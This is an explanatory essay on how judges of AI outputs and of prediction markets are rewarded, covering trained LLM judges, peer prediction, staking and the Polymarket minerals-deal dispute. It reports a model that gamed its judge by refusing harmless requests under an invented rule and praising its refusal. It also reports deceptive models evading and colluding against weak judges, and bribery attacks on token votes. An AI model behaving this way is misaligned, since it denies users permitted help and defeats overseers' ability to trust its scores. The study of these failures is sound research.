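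Subtracting a point for a wrong verdict lowered results on five of six tests. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the training method compares each verdict with others on the same question, so rewards of 1 and −1 give the judge much the same incentive as 1 and 0. A penalty would matter more if the judge could decline to answer. With 1 point for a right verdict, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, the judge would do best to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

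A reward for correct verdicts doesn't encourage a judge to report probabilities either, since a judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both name the answer they consider more likely. Later work has added other rewards to the one for correctness. *JudgePanel* (2026) standardises each reward before adding them together, so that a reward that varies widely doesn't dominate the total.

### A trained judge against a model that exploits it

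Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges on fixed sets of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used trained judges to train other models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which rewarded those models for finding the judges' weaknesses.

The researchers took OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the authority on quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen judges learned to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the authority's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of

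1 − (predicted score − authority's score)² / 81.

A judge that was off by 3 points earned 0.89. Under this rule, an unsure judge does best by reporting the average of the scores it considers possible, rounded to a whole number.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three other models, and had the authority grade those models' answers to 1,000 new requests. Models trained against non-reasoning judges reached almost the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the authority eventually fell. A larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it.

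Models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the authority. One of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to get these scores by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them and praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the ArenaHard benchmark. In creative writing, the small model beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning about the trick to the authority's instructions did not help.

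Accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict these failures. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the authority's reasoning scored 85.9 for agreement with the authority, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and a judge of the same size without that training scored 85.1. Only the first produced models that the authority scored highly. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used the authority's written criteria but didn't reason scored 89.7, and the authority's scores for the models it trained still collapsed.

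Better judges therefore shifted the gaming from tricks that fooled only the training judge to tricks that also fooled the authority. But the experiment does not show what accountability to the truth would achieve, because the judges were accountable to another language model with its own weaknesses. Reinforcement learning also improved their accuracy only a little. It mainly reduced badly formatted output from 5–10% of cases to less than 1%. Nobody corrected the judges as the evaluated models changed. A developer could have people label some of the new answers and retrain the judge on them, which would penalise it for the errors that gaming had exposed.

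It would help to know which of a judge's errors a model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that testing a judge reveals which bad answers it accepts, but not how often a model will produce them. Suppose a judge accepts one trick 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, but the model tries the first once in a million answers and the second once in a hundred. In 10,000 answers, the second will earn a reward about 30 times and the first probably never. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, as judged by the authority, improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, as one would expect if they had to find the trick by chance first.

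### Weighting judges and choosing what to check

A developer can give more weight to judges with a good record instead of retraining them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, did this for ten language models that scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, they trained a small statistical model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as length, complexity and topic. For each item, the system then chose the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their scores, weighted by that reliability. If one judge with a reliability of 0.9 gives a 4 and another with 0.6 gives a 2, the weighted average is 3.2 instead of 3.

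The researchers measured how closely each method's ranking matched the human one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. In ranking answers by how well they stuck to their sources, the best single judge scored 0.63, an equal average of all ten judges 0.58, and the new system 0.68. Fixed weights learned from human scores reached 0.65, so most of the new system's gain over an equal average could be had without choosing new weights for each item. Choosing them item by item mattered far more on another set of answers, judged for completeness, where the new system scored 0.54 and fixed weights 0.36. The new system has to be trained on human scores, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects.

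Human labels are expensive, so *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which verdicts people should check. The method estimates how likely a person is to agree with each verdict and requests human labels where the estimate is uncertain. It uses those labels to revise its estimates for similar cases, and reverses verdicts that it estimates are wrong. On 2,949 comparisons of answers about coding, GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with people's 63.9% of the time. The method raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard methods with 590 labels all made the verdicts worse.

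A small Qwen judge improved much more, from 53.7% to 77.7% with 279 labels. This result should be read with caution, because the standard methods reached at most 59.2% with 1,777 labels, and the new method's results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

Choosing the checks carefully seems to have contributed little. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the complete method gained 3.3 points, and a version that picked them at random still gained 2.8. Most of the benefit came from applying information from the labels to similar cases.

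Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on existing answers. They did not test answers from a model trained to exploit their methods. Such a model might learn to write in a style that gets it the most lenient judges, or to produce wrong answers that the system accepts with high confidence and so does not send for checking. A principal can guard against these wrong answers by checking some of the high-confidence verdicts at random. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, 30 random checks have a 79% chance of finding at least one error.

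### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

All of these methods need someone to establish the right answer for at least some items. Peer prediction needs no known answers because it compares each person's report with other people's reports. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Prelec asked people for their own answer and for a forecast of how others would answer, and rewarded answers that were more common than people had forecast. If 40% say yes when the average forecast was 25%, a yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. They then expect their opinion to be more common than others forecast, so they expect to score highest by answering honestly.

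*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) turns each person's report into a forecast of another person's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and two reviewers each independently reach the right conclusion 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a program is correct should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest report scores −0.63 on average under the logarithmic rule, and a false one scores −0.90.

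Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a later version of this idea to language models. Several models answer the same question. A judge, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer it read earns

ln(probability with help) − ln(probability without help).

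In the example with two reviewers, the judge starts with a probability of 0.5 for each conclusion and moves to 0.68 for whichever one it has just read. The first reviewer scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the second agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if the second disagrees. An honest reviewer averages 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.07, and one who reverses its conclusion averages −0.21.

The judge also receives a score, the sum of the two logarithms. Both are proper scoring rules, so the judge does best on average by reporting its real probabilities. In the example, its average score is −1.32, but it would be −1.50 if the judge reported 0.9 instead of 0.68.

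Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium under these payments, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. They also prove that honesty remains approximately best when beliefs differ, given enough models and judges. For multiple-choice questions with four options and moderate differences in belief, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% certainty could take nearly 1,500 of each, so this second theorem is more useful for understanding the idea than for explaining results from a handful of models.

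### Results with weak judges and deceptive models

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original Llama model, one of which was told to deceive. A judge with only 135 million parameters scored these answers by peer prediction, and the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost accuracy. Training on ordinary verdicts from the same judge, or from one with 7 billion parameters, worked less well.

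They also tested whether scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. An ordinary LLM judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the judge's size, and generally worked better as the size gap grew. The pattern also held for one of Wen and colleagues' models, which had learned from human feedback to mislead people.

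Qiu and colleagues compare the weak judge to a juror who can't work out the answer and has to rely on an informant. An honest informant helps this juror a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, so the gap between the informants' scores widens. A capable judge can predict most of the answer alone, so it learns less from either.

But the advantage did not change steadily with the judge's size. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the answers, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a judge of 0.5 billion parameters and on 77% with a judge of 1.5 billion. The figure fell to 44%, worse than chance, with a judge of 3 billion, then rose to 74% with a judge of 7 billion.

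Detecting deception is also different from detecting errors. The table shows how strongly scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations look low even when a score separates right answers from wrong ones well.

| Judge's parameters | Peer prediction | Ordinary LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
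| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

A principal with a judge about as capable as the models it evaluates should ask the judge for its verdict directly. Peer prediction is more useful when no such judge exists. The researchers suggest trying several judges on a few questions with known answers to find one that works. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

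### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a method that needs no probabilities from the judge. They show the judge two answers and ask whether both seem to come from the same task, such as summarising the same article. The score is the share of same-task pairs that the judge recognises minus the share of different-task pairs that it mistakes for same-task ones. If those shares are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7. It has the same form as t − f, the difference between the pass rates of good and gamed work.

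The method relies on a result from information theory that editing an answer without going back to the source cannot increase the information it shares with another answer. A model therefore cannot increase this shared information by distorting or padding its summary, and can reduce it by doing so.

The yes-or-no question also has a statistical advantage. The average of Qiu and colleagues' score over many answers estimates mutual information, the standard measure of how much one text reveals about another. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, without assumptions about how the answers are distributed, N pairs can't reliably certify more than about ln(2kN²) units of mutual information, where 1/k is an allowance for failure. With k = 20, certifying 100 units would take more than 10²⁰ pairs. The yes-or-no score can never exceed 1, and the corresponding limit on what 100 pairs can certify is above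 0.999.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini followed about 30 strategies on each of ten translation, summarisation and reviewing tasks, some faithful and others that distorted the content or involved little effort. The same model then judged either whether two answers came from the same source or which was better. Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored above a pair with one bad answer, where guessing would give 50%. On the nine translation and summarisation tasks, this happened 70% to 77% of the time with same-source judgments and 65% to 74% with quality judgments, although the quality judge could see the original task. On reviews of scientific papers, both methods were close to guessing, at 54% and 48%.

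The researchers then altered the text in four ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding meaningless padding. On summaries of Reddit posts, the same-source method fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while the quality judge went from 66% to between 54% and 67%. But these edits were fixed, not chosen by a model to raise its score. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could add as many recognisable details from the source as possible, whether or not they were useful. Their theorem doesn't cover that strategy, and training a model on the score would encourage it.

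The scores for summaries of news articles show another weakness.

| Summary | Same-source score | Quality judge with article | Quality judge without article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Faithful, by the model | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Altered facts | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| Invented conspiracy theory | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |

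Both quality judges preferred the conspiracy theories to the human summaries by a wide margin. The same-source score was almost the same for both, which is an improvement but still no basis for deciding what to publish. A conspiracy theory about an article can mention many of the same people and events as an honest summary.

### Agreement that carries no information

If a principal paid reviewers only for agreeing, they could all call every program correct without reading any. The 2005 scheme has a similar weakness. In the example, two reviewers who always say "correct" would earn −0.39 each, more than the −0.63 they earn by being honest.

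Qiu and colleagues' formula addresses this by subtracting how well the judge could have predicted without help. If every answer is "correct", a judge who knows this can predict it with certainty with or without help, so everyone gets zero. Giving the same answer every time is still an equilibrium, but it is worse than honest answers, which score 0.07.

This reply depends on the judge's expectations matching what the models do. A judge that still expects honest answers starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.68, so each empty agreement earns 0.31, more than four times the reward for honesty. Scoring the judge's own accuracy would reward it for adapting, but Qiu and colleagues left that score out of their experiments. They considered it unnecessary because weak models tend not to be deceptive, though even an honest judge can have outdated expectations.

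Their results show that groups of deceptive models can defeat the scheme. With four models answering and a 7-billion-parameter judge, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. A 360-million-parameter judge did better. Even with three deceivers, each model would on the whole have scored higher by being honest if the others hadn't changed their behavior. Qiu and colleagues describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

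Coordinated lying is harder to rule out than empty agreement. If both reviewers in the example reversed every conclusion, they would agree as often as before and get the same score of 0.07. Honest reporting scores at least as high as any other equilibrium, but not always higher. Including a few questions with known answers would expose a group that had reversed its conclusions.

### Errors that look like truth

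Peer prediction rewards models for revealing what they believe, which helps a principal only if those beliefs are accurate. LLM judges share many mistakes with one another, as do models that answer questions. Suppose three models share a misconception and a fourth does not. If the judge expects honest models to agree 68% of the time, the fourth model's score falls by 0.45 in each comparison when it gives the right answer, but would rise by 0.31 if it repeated the misconception.

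Qiu and colleagues reply that a better-informed model can help the judge predict less informed ones, as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This works if the answer includes an explanation that alerts the judge to the likely mistake, but it can't work for a bare yes or no. Their experiments used answers of several hundred words, including the reasoning, and in mathematics such reasoning probably reveals where others will go wrong. The poor results in general knowledge may be due to questions where a model either remembers a fact or doesn't.

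A unique insight can also lower an answer's score. In Robertson and Koyejo's test on scientific papers, human-written reviews had a same-source score of 0.82, lower than the 0.89 for low-effort reviews by GPT-4o-mini. All the machine-written reviews came from that one model, so they may have resembled each other in ways that had little to do with the papers. Robertson and Koyejo recommend using the score alongside expert judgment, not as a ranking by itself, because it measures what an answer shares with others rather than whether it is correct.

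Even so, a group's opinion can be a good guide to accuracy. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from several developers grade one another's answers from 1 to 10, with no reward for honesty. A model's average grade from the others correlated with its true accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on grade-school maths. The grades that models gave themselves correlated at only 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Both tests had been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. A principal can test for shared errors by including questions with known answers from the same subject. Where no such questions exist, neither method can reveal an error that every model makes.

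### When the payment is a training signal

The theorems describe participants who choose the highest-scoring strategy, whereas training only adjusts a model towards answers that scored well. The model may never try the honest strategy that is optimal under the theorems, or may settle on a worse one that happens to score well.

The theorems also assume that one participant changes its behaviour while the others stay the same. If a developer trains a single model and uses copies of it for every participant, all the copies change at once. They could then reverse their answers or settle into empty agreement without conspiring, because their parameters are identical. Using models from different developers, and training only one at a time, would come closer to meeting this assumption.

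Qiu and colleagues interpret the theorem to mean that training won't push models away from honesty once they have reached it. This is a weaker guarantee than that training will make them honest, but a stronger one than training with an ordinary LLM judge provides, because a model that already answers honestly may still be able to raise its score by flattering the judge. They also found that the scores worked on models that had never been trained on them, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the equilibrium.

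Their training experiment was an easy test of the scheme. They collected and scored all the answers in advance, and three of the four models that supplied them had no instructions to deceive. The model in training could not try a new trick, see whether the judge rewarded it and try again, as Liu and colleagues' models could for up to 1,200 steps. A harder test would compute peer-prediction scores during training, use them as the reward for at least 1,200 steps, and check against a hidden answer key whether accuracy rose with the scores.

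## Judges who stake money on their verdicts

A scoring rule can give a judge a negative score, but a principal can't easily collect a debt from someone who has left. Staking systems avoid this by collecting the stake in advance as a deposit. A judge can lose part of it for a wrong verdict, a penalty known as slashing. Many of these systems run on blockchains, public ledgers that strangers can use anonymously, so the deposit replaces the job or licence that a principal could otherwise threaten to take away.

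Someone still has to decide which verdicts were wrong. In most staking systems the judges do this by voting, and a verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the majority's. Community Notes treats its raters in a similar way, though they risk standing instead of money. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, attributes the frequent success of this method to voters wanting to match each other, since the truth is usually the most obvious answer to converge on. But if voters expect the others to choose a falsehood, they do best to choose it too.

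### A payoff rule for auditing AI reasoning

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes staking as a way to check the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. The system splits the reasoning into small steps and sends each step to several auditors, which may be programs, language models or people. Auditors first submit a scrambled version of their vote and reveal the vote only after everyone has submitted, so nobody can copy another auditor's vote.

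A human auditor earns R for a correct vote. An incorrect vote costs P with probability s, and otherwise nothing. An auditor who errs at rate e therefore expects

(1 − e)R − esP.

If R = 1, P = 5 and s = 0.5, an auditor who errs 10% of the time expects to earn 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 per verdict, and one who guesses expects to earn 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75. Anyone who errs more than about 29% of the time expects to lose money and has a reason to leave. Those who stay have a reason to be careful, because cutting their error rate from 20% to 10% raises their expected pay from 0.30 to 0.65.

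The table compares these amounts with an example from Huang and colleagues, who set R = 6 and P = 8 and assume that honest people err 30% of the time. In their system, s rises to a maximum of 0.5 as an auditor's record worsens, and the table uses 0.5 throughout.

| Auditor | Correct votes | Pay if R = 1, P = 5 | Pay if R = 6, P = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| Approves everything | 85% | 0.475 | 4.5 |
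| Honest, as TRUST assumes | 70% | −0.05 | 3.0 |
| Guesses | 50% | −0.75 | 1.0 |
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | −2.5 | −4.0 |

With the larger reward, even guessing pays. Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which guessers lost money, which presumably used harsher terms.

Approving everything is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of the steps in a model's reasoning are correct, so an auditor who approves every step without reading it can be right 85% of the time and catch no errors. With R = 1 and P = 5, careful reading earns only 0.175 more per step than approving everything, and an auditor whose time per step is worth more than that will stop reading. With the larger reward, approving everything earns more than the honest work that TRUST assumes. However, the steps that reach human auditors may be harder and contain more errors, which would reduce the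 earnings from approving everything.

Huang and colleagues suggest planting known errors and looking for auditors whose approval rate does not fall as the steps get harder. With R = 1 and P = 5, about 16% of all steps would have to be planted errors before blanket approval stopped paying. Fewer would be needed if the penalty for missing one were heavier.

All these calculations assume that someone knows whether each vote was correct. *TRUST* makes this assumption in its incentive analysis, and it leaves out programs and language models because it treats their votes as verifiable and always correct. Yet in the paper's own test on 200 reasoning samples with known answers, the best single language model was right 67.7% of the time and the whole system 72.4%.

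For ordinary steps, the group's verdict is the practical substitute for a known answer, and Huang and colleagues' discussion of free-riders describes auditors who collect rewards by happening to agree with the consensus. Suppose the consensus is right 72.4% of the time and a careful auditor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The auditor then agrees with the consensus on only 68% of steps. Scored against the consensus, the auditor expects to lose 0.12 per verdict, rather than earn the 0.65 expected when scored against the correct answer, and would have to learn to share the group's mistakes to make money.

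Another test simulated dishonest auditors by reversing some of the votes. With 20% reversed, accuracy fell to 63.4%, slightly better than the 61.4% for a simple majority of language models. The test measured how well the voting withstands dishonesty, but not whether stakes prevent it, because no auditor could choose whether to cheat.

### Networks that pay evaluators

Some networks pay strangers to run language models on their own computers, and have to find out whether the answers are any good. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulated a network that also pays strangers to do the evaluating. Several small evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 10, and the network combines their scores into a consensus, which determines everyone's pay. An evaluator earns more the closer it comes to the consensus,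 based on

1 − |own score − consensus| / 10,

minus a charge for computing costs. Evaluators post no deposit in this design. Those who stray from the consensus earn less and can lose influence over later scores.

The researchers made some evaluators dishonest. These evaluators added random noise to their scores, raised every score, lowered every score, or occasionally made large changes in either direction. Such evaluators can shift the consensus and cause the network to overpay for bad answers. Taking the median, or dropping the extreme scores before averaging (a trimmed mean), kept the consensus closer to an independent measure of quality than a simple average did.

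A made-up example shows how much dishonest scoring each method can withstand. Five honest evaluators would score a poor answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and dishonest ones score it 10. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest scores.

| Dishonest evaluators | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 1 of 5 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 10 |

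Once dishonest evaluators form a majority, they can set the median to whatever score they want. They also receive full marks for agreement, while an honest evaluator who gave a 4 gets 0.4.

The researchers' other defence increases an evaluator's influence whenever its score is within 5 points of the consensus and reduces it when the score is further away. That margin is wide on a ten-point scale, so an evaluator that adds 3 points to every score will usually stay within it and keep gaining influence. Honest evaluators gain influence faster, but the formula caps everyone's influence, so both can eventually reach the cap and count equally.

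Honest evaluators can also mislead the network if they run a bad model. A later paper, *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), reports that one off-the-shelf evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.363 with the paper's measure of quality, so it tended to prefer worse answers. If most participants ran this model, they would agree with one another and earn full pay, and the median would offer no protection. The researchers trained a replacement with an overall correlation of 0.747. Its correlation was 0.830 on answers to questions but only 0.199 on summaries, which they blame mainly on their crude measure of a summary's quality. They found both problems by comparing scores with an outside standard, and paying for agreement would not have revealed either.

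### Staking money to dispute an LLM judge

In other proposals, the stake comes from someone who challenges the judge. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market for questions that no future event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders bet on the answer and submit evidence, for example test questions with solutions. Once there is enough evidence, it determines which bets win, so a trader could profit by submitting false or irrelevant material.

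An LLM judge therefore screens each submission:

1. The judge accepts or rejects the evidence and explains why.
2. Traders who disagree bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the one willing to stake the most wins.
3. The challenger writes a counterargument, and the same judge decides again with the full history in view.
4. If the judge reverses itself, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

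Hossain and colleagues considered having traders check each other's evidence under peer prediction, but rejected the idea because its guarantees fail when the checkers have bets of their own. They argue that stakes avoid this problem because a trader gains nothing by challenging the judge without good reason to think the judge is wrong.

But the challengers have bets in the market too. Suppose the stake is 100 and the reward is 10. A trader with no bet should challenge only if the chance of a reversal is above 91%. A trader who would also win 1,000 in the market from a reversal should challenge if the chance is above 9%. The auction favours the second trader, who can afford to stake more. Hossain and colleagues recognise that rich traders could dominate disputes and propose limits on the size of stakes.

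Their argument also depends on the judge reversing itself only when it was wrong. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, two older judges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts when someone objected. With judges like those, anyone who stood to gain more than about 112 from a reversal could expect to profit by disputing a correct decision. A stronger judge may reverse fewer correct verdicts, but *Evidence Markets* is theoretical and includes no test of this. The judge stakes nothing, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it remains a central point of failure.

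### A minerals deal that had not happened

Polymarket, a large prediction market, has used staked voting to settle real bets. Its traders buy shares in an outcome, and each share pays a dollar if the market settles that way. A computer program can't tell, for example, whether two governments have reached an agreement, so Polymarket relies on a separate system called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains the procedure. Someone posts a bond and proposes an outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Those cases go to a vote among holders of UMA's tokens, who get more votes if they hold more tokens. Voting takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side lose some of their stake.

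In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April had about $7 million in trading volume. The two countries were still negotiating and had agreed nothing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone proposed "yes" prematurely, someone else challenged the proposal, and the token holders accepted the proposal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* dates the final ruling to 25 March, when there was still almost a week left for a deal. The correct verdict at that point was that it was too early to say.

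Suspicion fell on large token holders. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that one of them, under the name BornTooLate.eth, held about 1.3 million tokens, enough to be one of the five largest stakers, and voted yes. But the same article reports that none of the participants seems to have made much money from the ruling, which makes it less likely that someone simply bought votes to win a bet.

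Another explanation, from *SoK*, is that smaller voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a falsehood. Hiding the votes until the end doesn't prevent this if a large holder announces a position in advance. By October 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a ruling. If the distribution was similar in March, no single holder could have passed the ruling alone, but a few could have decided it together.

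A larger penalty would not have helped these smaller voters, because when the majority decides which answer is correct, a bigger stake puts more pressure on voters to conform. Suppose a voter earns 1 for matching the result and loses 2.5 for missing it. Someone who knows the answer is no, but thinks yes has a 60% chance of winning, expects −1.1 from an honest vote and −0.4 from a false one. Doubling the penalty to 5 increases the advantage of the false vote from 0.7 to 1.2.

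Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal, but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds (Malwa, 2025, CoinDesk). It stood by UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules. Traders who had correctly bet that no deal had yet happened lost their money, and anyone who had voted against the false ruling was penalized.

### Better proposals, the same final vote

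By August 2025 a new version of the system, the Managed Optimistic Oracle, had begun to handle proposals for Polymarket. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that the five busiest addresses made between 69% and 85% of proposals each month from September to November 2025, and that more than 99.7% of first proposals matched the final outcome.

That last figure is high largely because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final outcome. If people dispute 1.5% of proposals, agreement will be at least 98.5% even if every dispute succeeds. Reliable proposers are still useful, since more than half of the disputes that Liu and colleagues studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early, as in the minerals market.

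However, better proposals leave the final vote unchanged. *Whether Is Not When* (October 2026) still describes token holders as deciding disputes. Arguments over their rulings have continued. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

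Language models could provide a second opinion on these votes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five models rule on 259 disputed markets using information from before the vote. The best model agreed with the token holders 89.6% of the time. Because this measures agreement with the vote rather than accuracy, a model that had called the minerals market correctly would have counted as wrong. The cases where the best model disagreed would be a good place to look for bad rulings, although some questions have no clear answer. Wen and colleagues describe a market with more than $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether the outfit counted as a suit.

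### When a false ruling is worth more than the stake

UMA's designers rely on the idea that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But an attacker would still own the tokens afterwards and could sell them. Someone who buys tokens for $50 million, wins $5 million from a false ruling and sells the tokens after a 4% fall in price makes a profit of $3 million. They would lose money only if the price fell by more than 10%. Liu and colleagues object that a fall in the token's price is unrelated to what the attacker gained in a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost. *SoK* adds that each successful attack could lower the price further and make the next one cheaper.

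An attacker may not need to buy tokens. Suppose voters again earn 1 for matching the majority and lose 2.5 otherwise, and a briber promises 4 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority.

| Your vote | Most others vote falsely | Most others vote honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −2.5 | 1 |
| False | 1 | −2.5 + 4 = 1.5 |

In the P + epsilon attack, a briber promises voters who give a false answer more than the usual reward if they end up in the minority. Voting falsely then pays better whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, nobody is in the minority, and the briber pays nothing. The attack requires voters to trust that the briber would pay, but it works because voters face no penalty for a false answer that wins.

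Liu and colleagues propose removing that protection. In their design, token holders still vote on disputes, but anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, those who voted for the false outcome lose their stakes, which help compensate the traders who lost. The system accepts a disputed market only if the stake needed to control its vote at least equals the possible gain from a false ruling. If that gain is $5 million and a ruling needs 65% of the votes, voters must together stake about $7.7 million.

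Voters also need to be paid for checking the evidence, or they may not take part. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, rewards of up to about $120 per market were enough for 99% of the markets the system accepted. With checking assumed to be expensive, the reward needed for the same share stayed below $500. These figures exclude markets that could not attract enough stake.

A judge can lose no more than the stake, so its size relative to the possible gain matters. A voter who has staked 100 and would win 500 from a false ruling will lie even if a reviewer examines every vote. The same stake would be enough to deter an auditor who could save only 10 by reading carelessly, as long as a reviewer would catch more than a tenth of the resulting errors. Stakes therefore work better against carelessness than against judges who have bet on the result.

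The reviewer also needs to be disinterested. In late 2025, one market had over $59 million at stake on whether Polymarket's own American platform would open by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Polymarket could hardly have been a neutral reviewer of the question, which went to a token vote.

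Banning voters from betting on the markets they judge would address the conflict more directly, but it would be hard to enforce on a blockchain. As *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* points out, the records show addresses but not who owns them, so one person can vote from one address and bet from another.
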